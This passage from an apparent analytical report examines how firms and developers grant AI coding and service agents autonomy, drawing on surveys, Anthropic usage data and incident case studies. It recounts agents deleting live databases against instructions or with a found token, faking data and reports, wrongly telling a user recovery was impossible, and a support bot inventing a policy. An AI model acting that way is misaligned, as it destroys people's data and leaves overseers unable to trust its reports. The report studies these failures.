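Default settings are the simplest example. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a default under which the coding agent asked for approval before every file write and shell command. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated check blocks actions it classifies as risky and allows the rest without asking a person. Users who had never chosen a setting saw a notice, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Large organizations still had to opt in, though Anthropic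 planned to change their default too. At one customer, Garner Health, administrators made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

Anthropic defended the change by claiming that its automated check catches more dangerous commands than people do. But users who never read the announcement got the same setting as those who read it and were convinced, so a count of permissions can't distinguish between the two groups. Firms are even less involved when an agent comes inside software they already use, since they inherit the vendor's security decisions, as the newsletter Resilient Cyber notes.

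Credentials often allow more than the work requires because broad ones are easier to set up. Many Google services accept any one of several permissions for the same request, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) quotes Google's documentation as leaving the choice to the developer. A developer in a hurry may take the broadest, which is least likely to cause an error later. Permissions also accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to a common standard for connecting agents to tools, describes connections that gain permissions with each new feature and keep them after the feature is removed.

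The habit of granting excess permissions is older than AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that automate software projects, had more permissions than they needed. Claims about AI agents can't explain excess access in ordinary scripts, so they probably don't explain all of it in agents either. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 "skills" (about 10%), packages that extend what an agent can do. The two studies measured excess differently, so the lower rate doesn't show that skills are safer than workflows.

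Agents also use access they don't need when they have it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites results from 544 scenarios, where six of 11 models chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. In the decision rule, an unnecessary permission raises *L* and adds nothing to *g*.

Approval fatigue can make an agent autonomous in practice even when its settings require approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Responses to dangerous commands are better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.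 An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic benefits from these results because they support a product change that lets its agent run longer. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than real developers. The decline as the number of prompts grew is harder to explain that way.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where those who reviewed each action separately rejected about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw. But they had only 18 actions to consider, each with a description, while developers may face hundreds of prompts, and the text doesn't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a routine-looking command to run a setup script, which can contain any code. Of the paper's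 290 reports of mishandled files, 80 involved users who had switched approvals off and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the consequences clear.

Fatigue also changes the decision rule, which assumed a careful person. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of the mistakes made by the 98% refund agent with wide credentials, the missed mistakes cost the shop $86.40 more per refund than careful approval would. Letting the agent act alone costs $80.40 more than careful approval, which is less than the tired clerk's approvals cost because it saves the clerk's time. A manager who noticed this could reasonably drop the approval step without believing any of the vendor's claims. Limiting the credentials to $500 would still be much better than either option.

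*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Finally, managers may order staff to adopt AI. Barry reports an EY poll in which 85% of technology leaders put speed to market and quick iteration first, while 15% insisted on full validation before launch. More than half of departments' AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure is one factor in how closely software practitioners check an agent's work. Neither study measured whether an order to adopt AI led anyone to grant wider permissions, so the evidence for this route is weaker than for defaults or fatigue.

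Such an order can also reverse the usual sequence. A team that must automate refunds by the end of the quarter may decide to let the agent act alone, then look for a benchmark score or customer story for the approval request. An auditor who later read the file would find a vendor's claim followed by a broad permission, and could easily conclude that the claim had persuaded the team.

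## How much autonomy organizations grant: surveys and usage records

Surveys about AI agents measure three things that are easy to confuse: how many firms use agents, how many run them in production (on live systems, with real customers or data), and how many let them act without a person's approval. For example, a shop whose agent drafts refunds for a clerk to approve is using an agent in production, but the agent can't issue refunds by itself.

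### Using agents and running them in production

Most executives who answer surveys now say their firms use agents. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that 65% of the 500 senior executives surveyed by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, said their organizations were using them. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 92% of executives reported widespread or moderate use. Okta sells software that controls who and what can log in to a firm's systems, so it gains if customers believe agents are widespread.

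These figures are accurate only if executives can recognize an agent. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, only 13% of leaders said they could easily tell an agent from an assistant or a simple chatbot. Agent washing may therefore raise the adoption figures without anyone granting an agent any access.

Production figures are lower. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that 44% of organizations had agents in production in select departments and 23% had enterprise-wide integration in some areas. Adoption has probably risen considerably since early 2025. In Gartner's January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, 31% were waiting for the technology to develop. ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?* also cites a 2025 EY survey in which only 14% of senior leaders said their company had fully implemented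 agentic AI.

### Acting without approval

Five sources from the second half of 2026 come closer to measuring autonomy. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a survey by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey by the market research company Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The article quotes the head of Avanade, a consultancy, but names no sponsor. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes an August survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) gives survey results from Caylent, a cloud services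 company. All the respondents were already exploring agents. *企業導入AI Agent真實現況曝光 僅5%放手自動化工作流程* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, covers data that the software company Progress released on customers of its analytics product Domo.

| Reported by | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Campus Technology (Caylent) | The firm runs agents autonomously in production | 59.5% |
| Pogorelec (Vanson Bourne) | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes processes with no human approval | 54% to 59%, by type of AI |
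| EconoTimes (EY) | Agents may make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Plumb (VentureBeat) | Some low-risk agents may change production systems without human validation | 27% |
| EconoTimes (EY) | Agents may start financial transactions | 21% |
| EconoTimes (EY) | Agents may sign and execute contracts | 19% |
| 商傳媒 (Domo customers) | Agents may run data flows and workflows automatically | About 5% |

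Much of the range from 5% to nearly 60% probably comes from differences in what the surveys counted. Vanson Bourne's types of AI include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which firms ran without approvals long before agents were on the market. Caylent's 59.5% includes 36% who run agents "within defined guardrails", which could include having a person approve each action. VentureBeat asked the clearest question, but its sample was small and self-selected. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about seven points on the 27%.

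The Domo figure comes from the vendor's customer data rather than an opinion poll, and Domo has little reason to understate how much customers trust its agents. But Domo is an analytics product, and about 90% of its AI customers use agents to explore and query data, so many of them may have no workflow they want to automate.

EY's question about payments measures access at least as much as autonomy. An agent that starts a refund through Stripe has access to the payment system, but by default a reviewer must approve the refund before the money is sent. On the more specific questions, between 19% and 27% of organizations said they allow agents to take consequential actions, and some of those organizations may still require approval.

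VentureBeat's results also changed quickly between July and August. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed unreviewed production changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. More of the August respondents were final purchasing decision-makers, but the fall was larger within that group, from 88% to 61%.

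Separate groups of volunteers answered the two surveys, so the fall may reflect differences in who replied more than a change in what firms allow. If the fall is real, firms became more cautious in the same month that Anthropic told customers its automated check caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Plumb notes that the data don't establish a cause.

### Controls and wider permissions

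EY found that organizations with better controls were more willing to let agents act alone. Only 6% of its respondents, or about 105 organizations, could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%.

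Together, those answers imply that about 34% of all respondents would accept unapproved transactions, more than the 21% whose agents can start a transaction. Willingness seems to exceed access here, perhaps because a survey answer doesn't commit respondents to anything.

RCPmag's *Enterprise AI agents move into production* (2026) reports that 98% of leaders in Caylent's survey would let agents change production systems under specific conditions, and 83% ranked stronger guardrails at least as high as model intelligence for speeding adoption. EY and Caylent both sell help with deploying AI, so they have a commercial interest in these answers. It is also uncertain whether controls lead firms to grant autonomy or the reverse, since a firm that has already decided to automate payments has a reason to build the controls first.

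### Excess permissions and unintended actions

Security vendors sponsor some of the research on agent failures, and alarming results help them sell their products. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Akto, which sells security for agents, reported that organizations were deploying agents that could take actions but were not applying the governance that new technology normally gets. Okta asked whether organizations had experienced "any AI-related security issues or close calls" in the past year, which would include both an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot and an agent deleting a database.

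Surveys by other companies have the same weakness. In EY's survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention or remediation. Because almost everyone gave the same answer and the survey didn't assess severity, readers can't use this result to tell careful firms from careless ones.

In the VentureBeat survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test agents before deployment said that an agent or other language model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Pogorelec reports that 25% of companies that deployed or scaled AI quickly had lost visibility, control or agent permissions. Plumb also links to a VentureBeat report in which 22 of 37 companies that enforce agent permissions still had agents sharing credentials. A shared credential has to cover everything that any of the agents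 using it needs, so each agent probably has more access than its own work requires.

Approval steps don't always involve much checking either. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports a survey of data chiefs in which 72% said they would approve agents' critical decisions even when they couldn't review the reasons. Only 11% believed autonomous agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring and regulatory compliance.

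### Developers who approve without looking

The most useful independent survey comes from two American universities. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses from 203 developers who use coding agents. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. The developers were volunteers, so the survey's percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

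Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remainder includes each person's own variation across activities and measurement error. Since 79% of the sample used Claude Code, most had chosen a product with the same public description. That description can't by itself explain why some developers allowed agents much more autonomy than others did, though some may have read it more often or believed it more.

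Even when agents asked for approval, 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or connecting to outside services, without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully were almost as likely to do this as everyone else (61% compared with 67%). Only 20% of the sample logged or audited what their agents did.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. If knowing about risks doesn't make users more careful, correcting an exaggerated safety claim may not either.

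Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant more autonomy. In two-thirds of the 175 usable answers, developers asked for more reliable work, and in 59% they asked for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo. A better benchmark score would address only the request for reliability, and only if developers believed the score applied to their own work.

### What Anthropic saw in its own product

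Usage records show how often developers click "approve", which developers themselves may misremember. Anthropic's February 2026 study examined Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or looking up an order.

As Claude Code users gained experience, their use of full auto-approve rose from about 20% of sessions to over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until the agent stops or the user interrupts it. Anthropic argues that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

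That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help in 7%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

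The rise in auto-approve could also have occurred without any user changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave, the auto-approve rate rises from 20% to 40%. The users in Anthropic's chart signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day and was an unusually heavy user. Tracking the same users over time would show how much of the rise came from growing trust.

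Anthropic reports that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and it often labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats 80% as an upper limit for direct human oversight. But it can't see any review that happens later in a customer's own systems, so it may also have missed some oversight.

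The 0.8% figure looks reassuring partly because it is a share of tool calls rather than jobs. DeepL's refund agent reads information in four steps and moves money in the fifth. If each step is one call and the refund can't be undone, only 20% of the agent's calls are irreversible, but every job it completes includes an irreversible call. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit dozens of files before doing anything permanent.

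People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work.

Later data from Anthropic suggest that users grant wider permissions than the auto-approve figures alone indicate. In August, the company reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python script to run, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

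Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission prompts, so they did pay attention to some requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a prompt may show only a command. The difference fits with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers wanted to see what agents are doing and why.

Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry them out. One instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert in the subject. Vendor claims presumably matter most to novices, who have the least knowledge to check them against,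 yet novices delegated less per instruction. This may be because experts give instructions that an agent can follow for longer. The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where people are least likely to be watching.

### Did new releases lengthen the longest runs?

Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which is Anthropic's best evidence about why they lengthened. This pattern favors experience over launch publicity as the cause, because experience builds up gradually across many users, while announcements arrive on particular days.

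This inference has several problems. Everyone in the data had already adopted Claude Code, so the curve can't show whether vendors' claims persuaded them to install it or influenced the permissions they chose on the first day. Newer users auto-approved everything in about a fifth of sessions, even though the default at the time was to ask for approval. Long experience with the product can't explain that, but experience with similar tools, impatience or the product's reputation might, and vendors' claims contribute to that reputation.

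Turn length is also a poor measure of how much autonomy users grant. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so a launch could increase users' trust without making turns longer. The chart shows a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and tracks only the longest turn in a thousand. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic attributes partly to a doubling of its user base. If new users can lower the figure, other changes in who uses the product may have contributed to its earlier rise.

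The pattern was less smooth after January. The AI newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound in Anthropic's chart with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used Claude Code records from other companies and found that the longest turns with Opus 4.6 held steady at 70 to 100 minutes. With the next model, Opus 4.7, the longest turns started lower, climbed above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 by late April.

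This looks like a temporary launch effect. The analysts think users were exploring what the new model could do and gradually coming to trust it. Publicity could also have encouraged them to try longer jobs, but publicity is strongest on the first day, so the low start is slight evidence against that explanation. The times also include waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, so its run time is weak evidence of how much anyone trusted it.

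The smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that launch publicity has little effect on how long existing users let agents run, and it provides almost no evidence about how firms choose a product or set its initial permissions.

### Does access lag behind capability?

Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make a similar argument. All three companies sell agents.

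The autonomy an agent exercises can be much less than the autonomy its user grants. A developer may turn on full auto-approve and then ask for a small edit that takes 45 seconds, about the length of the median turn. This makes the overhang look larger, although the developer withheld no autonomy. Anthropic contrasts its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours. But it warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures task difficulty, not the model's running time.

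The better evidence is that Anthropic's own staff had more success while intervening less. But this doesn't show that even less supervision would have worked, and few customers know the model as well as its developers do.

The August data provide more support. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Developers who keep manual approval may work on riskier systems, which would exaggerate the difference. Auto mode also replaces human approval with an automated check, so the comparison doesn't cover removing approval altogether. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

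Independent evidence on automated checks is less favorable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the user's request. Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in auto mode had succeeded, but the software developer Simon Willison was cautious, writing that he "would love to believe" the company had solved the problem.

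Some firms do hold agents back. In an IBM and Oxford Economics survey of 1,667 executives, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). The figure doesn't distinguish delays that left a capable agent idle from delays in which a reviewer found a real problem.

An overhang is most plausible in software development, where tests catch many errors and developers can undo most changes. Anthropic says that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take significant effort. Refunds probably fall in between. A shop can check a refund against its policy in a minute or two, but it may never recover money it has paid to a fraudster. The same company can give its coding agents too little autonomy and its agents with payment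 credentials too much.

### Has anyone asked buyers what persuaded them?

A few surveys come close to measuring whether vendor claims lead organizations to grant agents more autonomy. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, asked companies which criteria most influence their final decision to buy AI tools. The answers can help explain why a shop chose one refund agent over another, but not why it later removed the approval step. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said what would persuade them to grant more autonomy in future, not what had persuaded them so far. Salerno and colleagues came closer when they found that trust in a vendor made 57% of respondents more willing to approve requests, but that trust combines reputation with experience.

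Permission settings are also an imperfect record of what buyers believe. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by a language model. A user who wants only a narrow exception, such as unattended refunds below $50, may have to accept much more automation than that.

In a useful survey, researchers would ask the person who set the permission, within days of the decision, which vendor materials they had seen, whether they had tried the agent, what the default was and who had wanted the change. The researchers would then compare the answers with the actual settings, since Wu and colleagues found that people who say they require approval may not read the requests.

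Vendors could run a stronger test by randomly sending new customers either a cautious or an enthusiastic welcome page for the same agent, keeping the defaults identical, and recording the approval settings after one day, one month and six months. A gap on the first day that disappeared by the sixth month would mean that claims influence the initial permissions and customers then adjust them with experience. If the gap persisted, claims would have a lasting effect, perhaps because nobody revisits the settings. Anthropic already has records of how users' approval settings change with experience, but it would also need to know what each customer had read before choosing their settings.

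## Documented agent failures and the claims that preceded them

After a failure, angry customers often explain in public what they had believed about the product and how the agent got so much access. Surveys rarely cover either point. These accounts are easier to compare when each is checked for what the vendor had claimed, whether the deployer said it relied on that claim, what access the agent had and who set it, and whether narrower access or an approval step would have prevented the harm. Whether the deployer said it relied on the claim matters most here, because the answer may connect the claim to the access.

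### Replit and the deleted database

Replit sells a platform for "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI agent. It called itself "The safest place for vibe coding", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). It also promoted the story of an operations manager with no coding skills whose software had saved his company $145,000. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, built an app on Replit and posted about it as he went.

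Lemkin's first posts were enthusiastic. On July 12 he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours, and he liked that Replit partly tested its own work. By July 17 he called it the most addictive app he had ever used. In three and a half days he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he expected to spend about $8,000 a month.

The next day he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Then he found that it had deleted his database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, by SaaStr's count.

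The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, because it had destroyed every version and Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. On July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked after all, and he resumed building the same day. On July 20 he declared another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

Some details are uncertain. SaaStr writes that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters about changing code, while The Register quotes Lemkin on the warnings just after describing a database the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people. Fortune quotes the agent as saying it had "destroyed months of work", which is hard to reconcile with SaaStr's statement that the project had lasted nine days. The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts, and considers "production" a grand word for a quickly built test project.

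Lemkin's posts, as The Register quotes them, don't mention the slogan. They describe several days when the product worked well and he enjoyed using it, which explains his trust at least as well as advertising does. The Cadillac drivers similarly gained confidence from a pleasant drive. SaaStr's later article comes closest to blaming a claim. It includes the sentence "Overselling AI capabilities leads to dangerous overreliance and incidents like Lemkin's," but doesn't identify the claim that misled him.

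Lemkin did say that he had relied on one statement, which came from the agent. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion and found out it was wrong. The Stack notes that Replit's quick start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. The documentation was again a better guide than the more persuasive source, here the vendor's own agent describing the vendor's product. The agent's mistake led Lemkin to trust a working recovery tool too little.

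Replit had determined most of the agent's access. It hosted both the agent and the database, the agent could change the database directly, and an app used the same database for testing and for live customers. SaaStr half accepts the blame ("Our fault?") and says it had never imagined that testing and live use would share a database. Lemkin chose to put real records into the app and to keep using the agent after it had faked data. But SaaStr says the platform gave him no way to discuss plans with the agent without risking changes, and no way to enforce a freeze. He could only tell the agent not to make changes, and it kept its access to the database.

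The slogan may have helped persuade him to choose Replit or trust it with real data. But it wasn't why the agent could delete live records, since every customer with the same kind of app had the same setup.

Separate development and production databases would have prevented the loss, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, evidently agreed. In a July 20 post reproduced by SFist (2025), he wrote of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible," and announced that Replit had begun separating the databases automatically. He offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also promised easier restoration, a planning-only mode, and access for the agent to the company's documentation, so that it would stop giving customers wrong information about recovery. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's 2026 documentation still describes development and production databases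 that run on different infrastructure.

An enforced approval step for destructive commands would probably have worked too. Lemkin was following the project closely, and if he had been away, the command would have stayed blocked until he reviewed it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

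The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required an API token, a key that lets one program give instructions to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, and in nine seconds Railway deleted the volume, along with the live database and backups stored on it.

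On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and Crane confirmed on Monday that Railway had recovered the missing data, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). The lasting harm was much smaller than his first post suggested, though his customers still lost a weekend to emergency work.

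Crane blames the vendors' marketing. He says Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop actions that "could alter or destroy production environments", and that its blog recommends human approval for privileged operations. He complains that Railway markets its volume backups as protection against data loss, and that it promoted a way to connect AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. He adds that PocketOS was paying for the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules, as vendors advise.

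Crane's evidence of reliance is stronger than Lemkin's. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). But he doesn't say that a claim led him to loosen any setting. He is more specific about the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. He writes that "we would never have stored it" had they known it could also delete volumes. His complaint there is that Railway failed to warn them, not that someone exaggerated what the agent could do.

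The agent at PocketOS got access to the live database because it could read the files on a developer's computer, one of which contained a powerful key. Nobody at the company seems to have decided to give it that access.

#### What Cursor's documentation promised

Cursor's security pages were more cautious than the sentence Crane quotes. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, as it stood about two weeks after the deletion, tells customers that written rules are "suggestions, not guarantees" and that nothing separates the agent from the user's account. For firm limits, it recommends hooks, which are scripts that can block chosen commands before they run. Customers have to set these up. Crane afterwards also described written rules as "advisory, not enforcing".

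In its message, the agent said it had broken a rule against destructive git commands. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume without using it. A reader can see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion, but a hook that blocked only git commands would have let the request through.

Cursor's documentation also says that users must approve every terminal command by default. Cursor's *Agent Security* advises customers never to use the "Run Everything" mode, which skips all safety checks. Under the documented default, someone would have seen the request to Railway before it was sent. Perhaps a developer had turned on auto-approve or approved the command without reading it. The default may also have been less strict in practice than documented. In a forum post titled *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, one user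 complained that a default setting let the agent run any command inside the workspace.

Crane's complaint that there was "No confirmation step" is about Railway. Neither he, Farrant nor Leib says which approval setting PocketOS used in Cursor, and that is the most important fact missing from the case for judging whether vendors' claims widen permissions. The deletion would be a clear example of a claim leading to harm if PocketOS had turned approvals off because it trusted Cursor's guardrails, but an example of approval fatigue if a tired developer had clicked "approve".

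#### The agent, the token and the backups

The agent made the first mistake when it guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane presents the agent's written explanation as a confession, "the agent on the record". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more careful, noting that such systems generate text from patterns and may apologize to please the user. The apology is therefore poor evidence of why the agent ran the command, although the command itself is good evidence of what the agent did.

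Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. But in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

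Both can be right, because the narrower tokens he describes limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do there. A token confined to the test environment would presumably have protected the live database. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, even one confined to that project might have been able to delete the live volume. After the incident, a user was still writing that "Scoped API keys would be nice" in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread begun by sungkhum on Railway's forum.

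The backups determined how long the outage lasted. Railway kept a customer's volume backups on the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume would delete them. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer had asked for any. After the deletion, Railway's interface made the backups look unavailable, so Crane spent the weekend believing that three months of data might be gone. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that restoring the data took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

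Several separate changes could have prevented the harm or reduced it:

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each terminal command | PocketOS, through Cursor's settings | Someone could have refused the request, if they read it |
| No powerful token in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent would have had no key, unless it found another |
| A token that could only manage domains | Railway | Railway would have refused the deletion |
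| A delay before deletion | Railway | PocketOS could have undone the deletion |
| Visible backups stored elsewhere | Railway and PocketOS | A much shorter outage |

Railway already had the fourth safeguard, but only for people. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program's deletion request took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both. The delay suits a firm that doesn't know how far to trust an agent, because it reduces the loss from a mistake (*L* in the decision rule) without slowing the agent's other work.

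According to Crane, Cooper first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Masad had said almost the same about Replit nine months earlier. Neither executive argued that customers should have expected that an agent could do this, although Cooper later stressed that the customer's AI had held a token with full permissions.

Railway's reply also contains a new capability claim. Abdelwahab recommends the company's connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations, and writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with it. The fixed set limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from using a permitted operation on the wrong project. A customer who believed the claim might supervise the agent less.

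When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Cursor changed its approval settings soon afterwards, though its changelog gives no reason. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company retired the "Ask Every Time" option for new users on May 22, though they can still get the same behavior by leaving their list of permitted commands empty. A week later, it made Auto-review the recommended default. In this mode, known-safe actions run immediately, some commands run inside a restricted area, and an AI classifier reviews the rest.

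Under the current rules, a request to delete a Railway volume would probably reach the classifier, which Cursor warns makes mistakes, because Railway isn't among the sites that restricted commands can contact by default. A separate protection prevents the agent from deleting files automatically, but it may not recognize a web request that deletes data on another company's servers. In October Cursor added an option that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the workspace. By default, the agent can still read them without asking, including any that contain a token.

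### A support bot that invented a rule

Most of the well-documented failures involve coding agents, partly because their users post a lot and can publish the exact command. One of the clearest cases outside coding also involved Cursor, this time as the company that deployed the agent.

In April 2025, Cursor users were unexpectedly logged out. When some asked why, an AI support agent named Sam replied by email that this was due to a new login policy. No such policy existed. Some users reportedly canceled their subscriptions. Fortune reported that Michael Truell, a Cursor cofounder, apologized on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

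It isn't known what any vendor had claimed about the system behind Sam, or whether Cursor relied on such a claim, so the case offers no evidence on the first two questions, but it is more useful on the last two. As far as the reports show, the agent needed very little access to do damage, because it only had to answer emails. Narrower credentials wouldn't have helped. A person who knew the company's policies and read the draft would have caught the mistake, though reading every draft would have removed much of the saving. Cursor could also have limited Sam to answers based on a published policy and had it pass other questions to staff.

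The harm at PocketOS depended on a key that the agent should never have been able to find, while the harm at Cursor came from letting software issue statements on the company's behalf without review. A buyer who checks only which systems an agent can reach would notice the risk of an exposed key but could easily miss the risk of unreviewed statements.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two reversals in customer service are poor examples of firms believing the hype about AI and then having to retreat, though commentators often cite them as proof that this happened.

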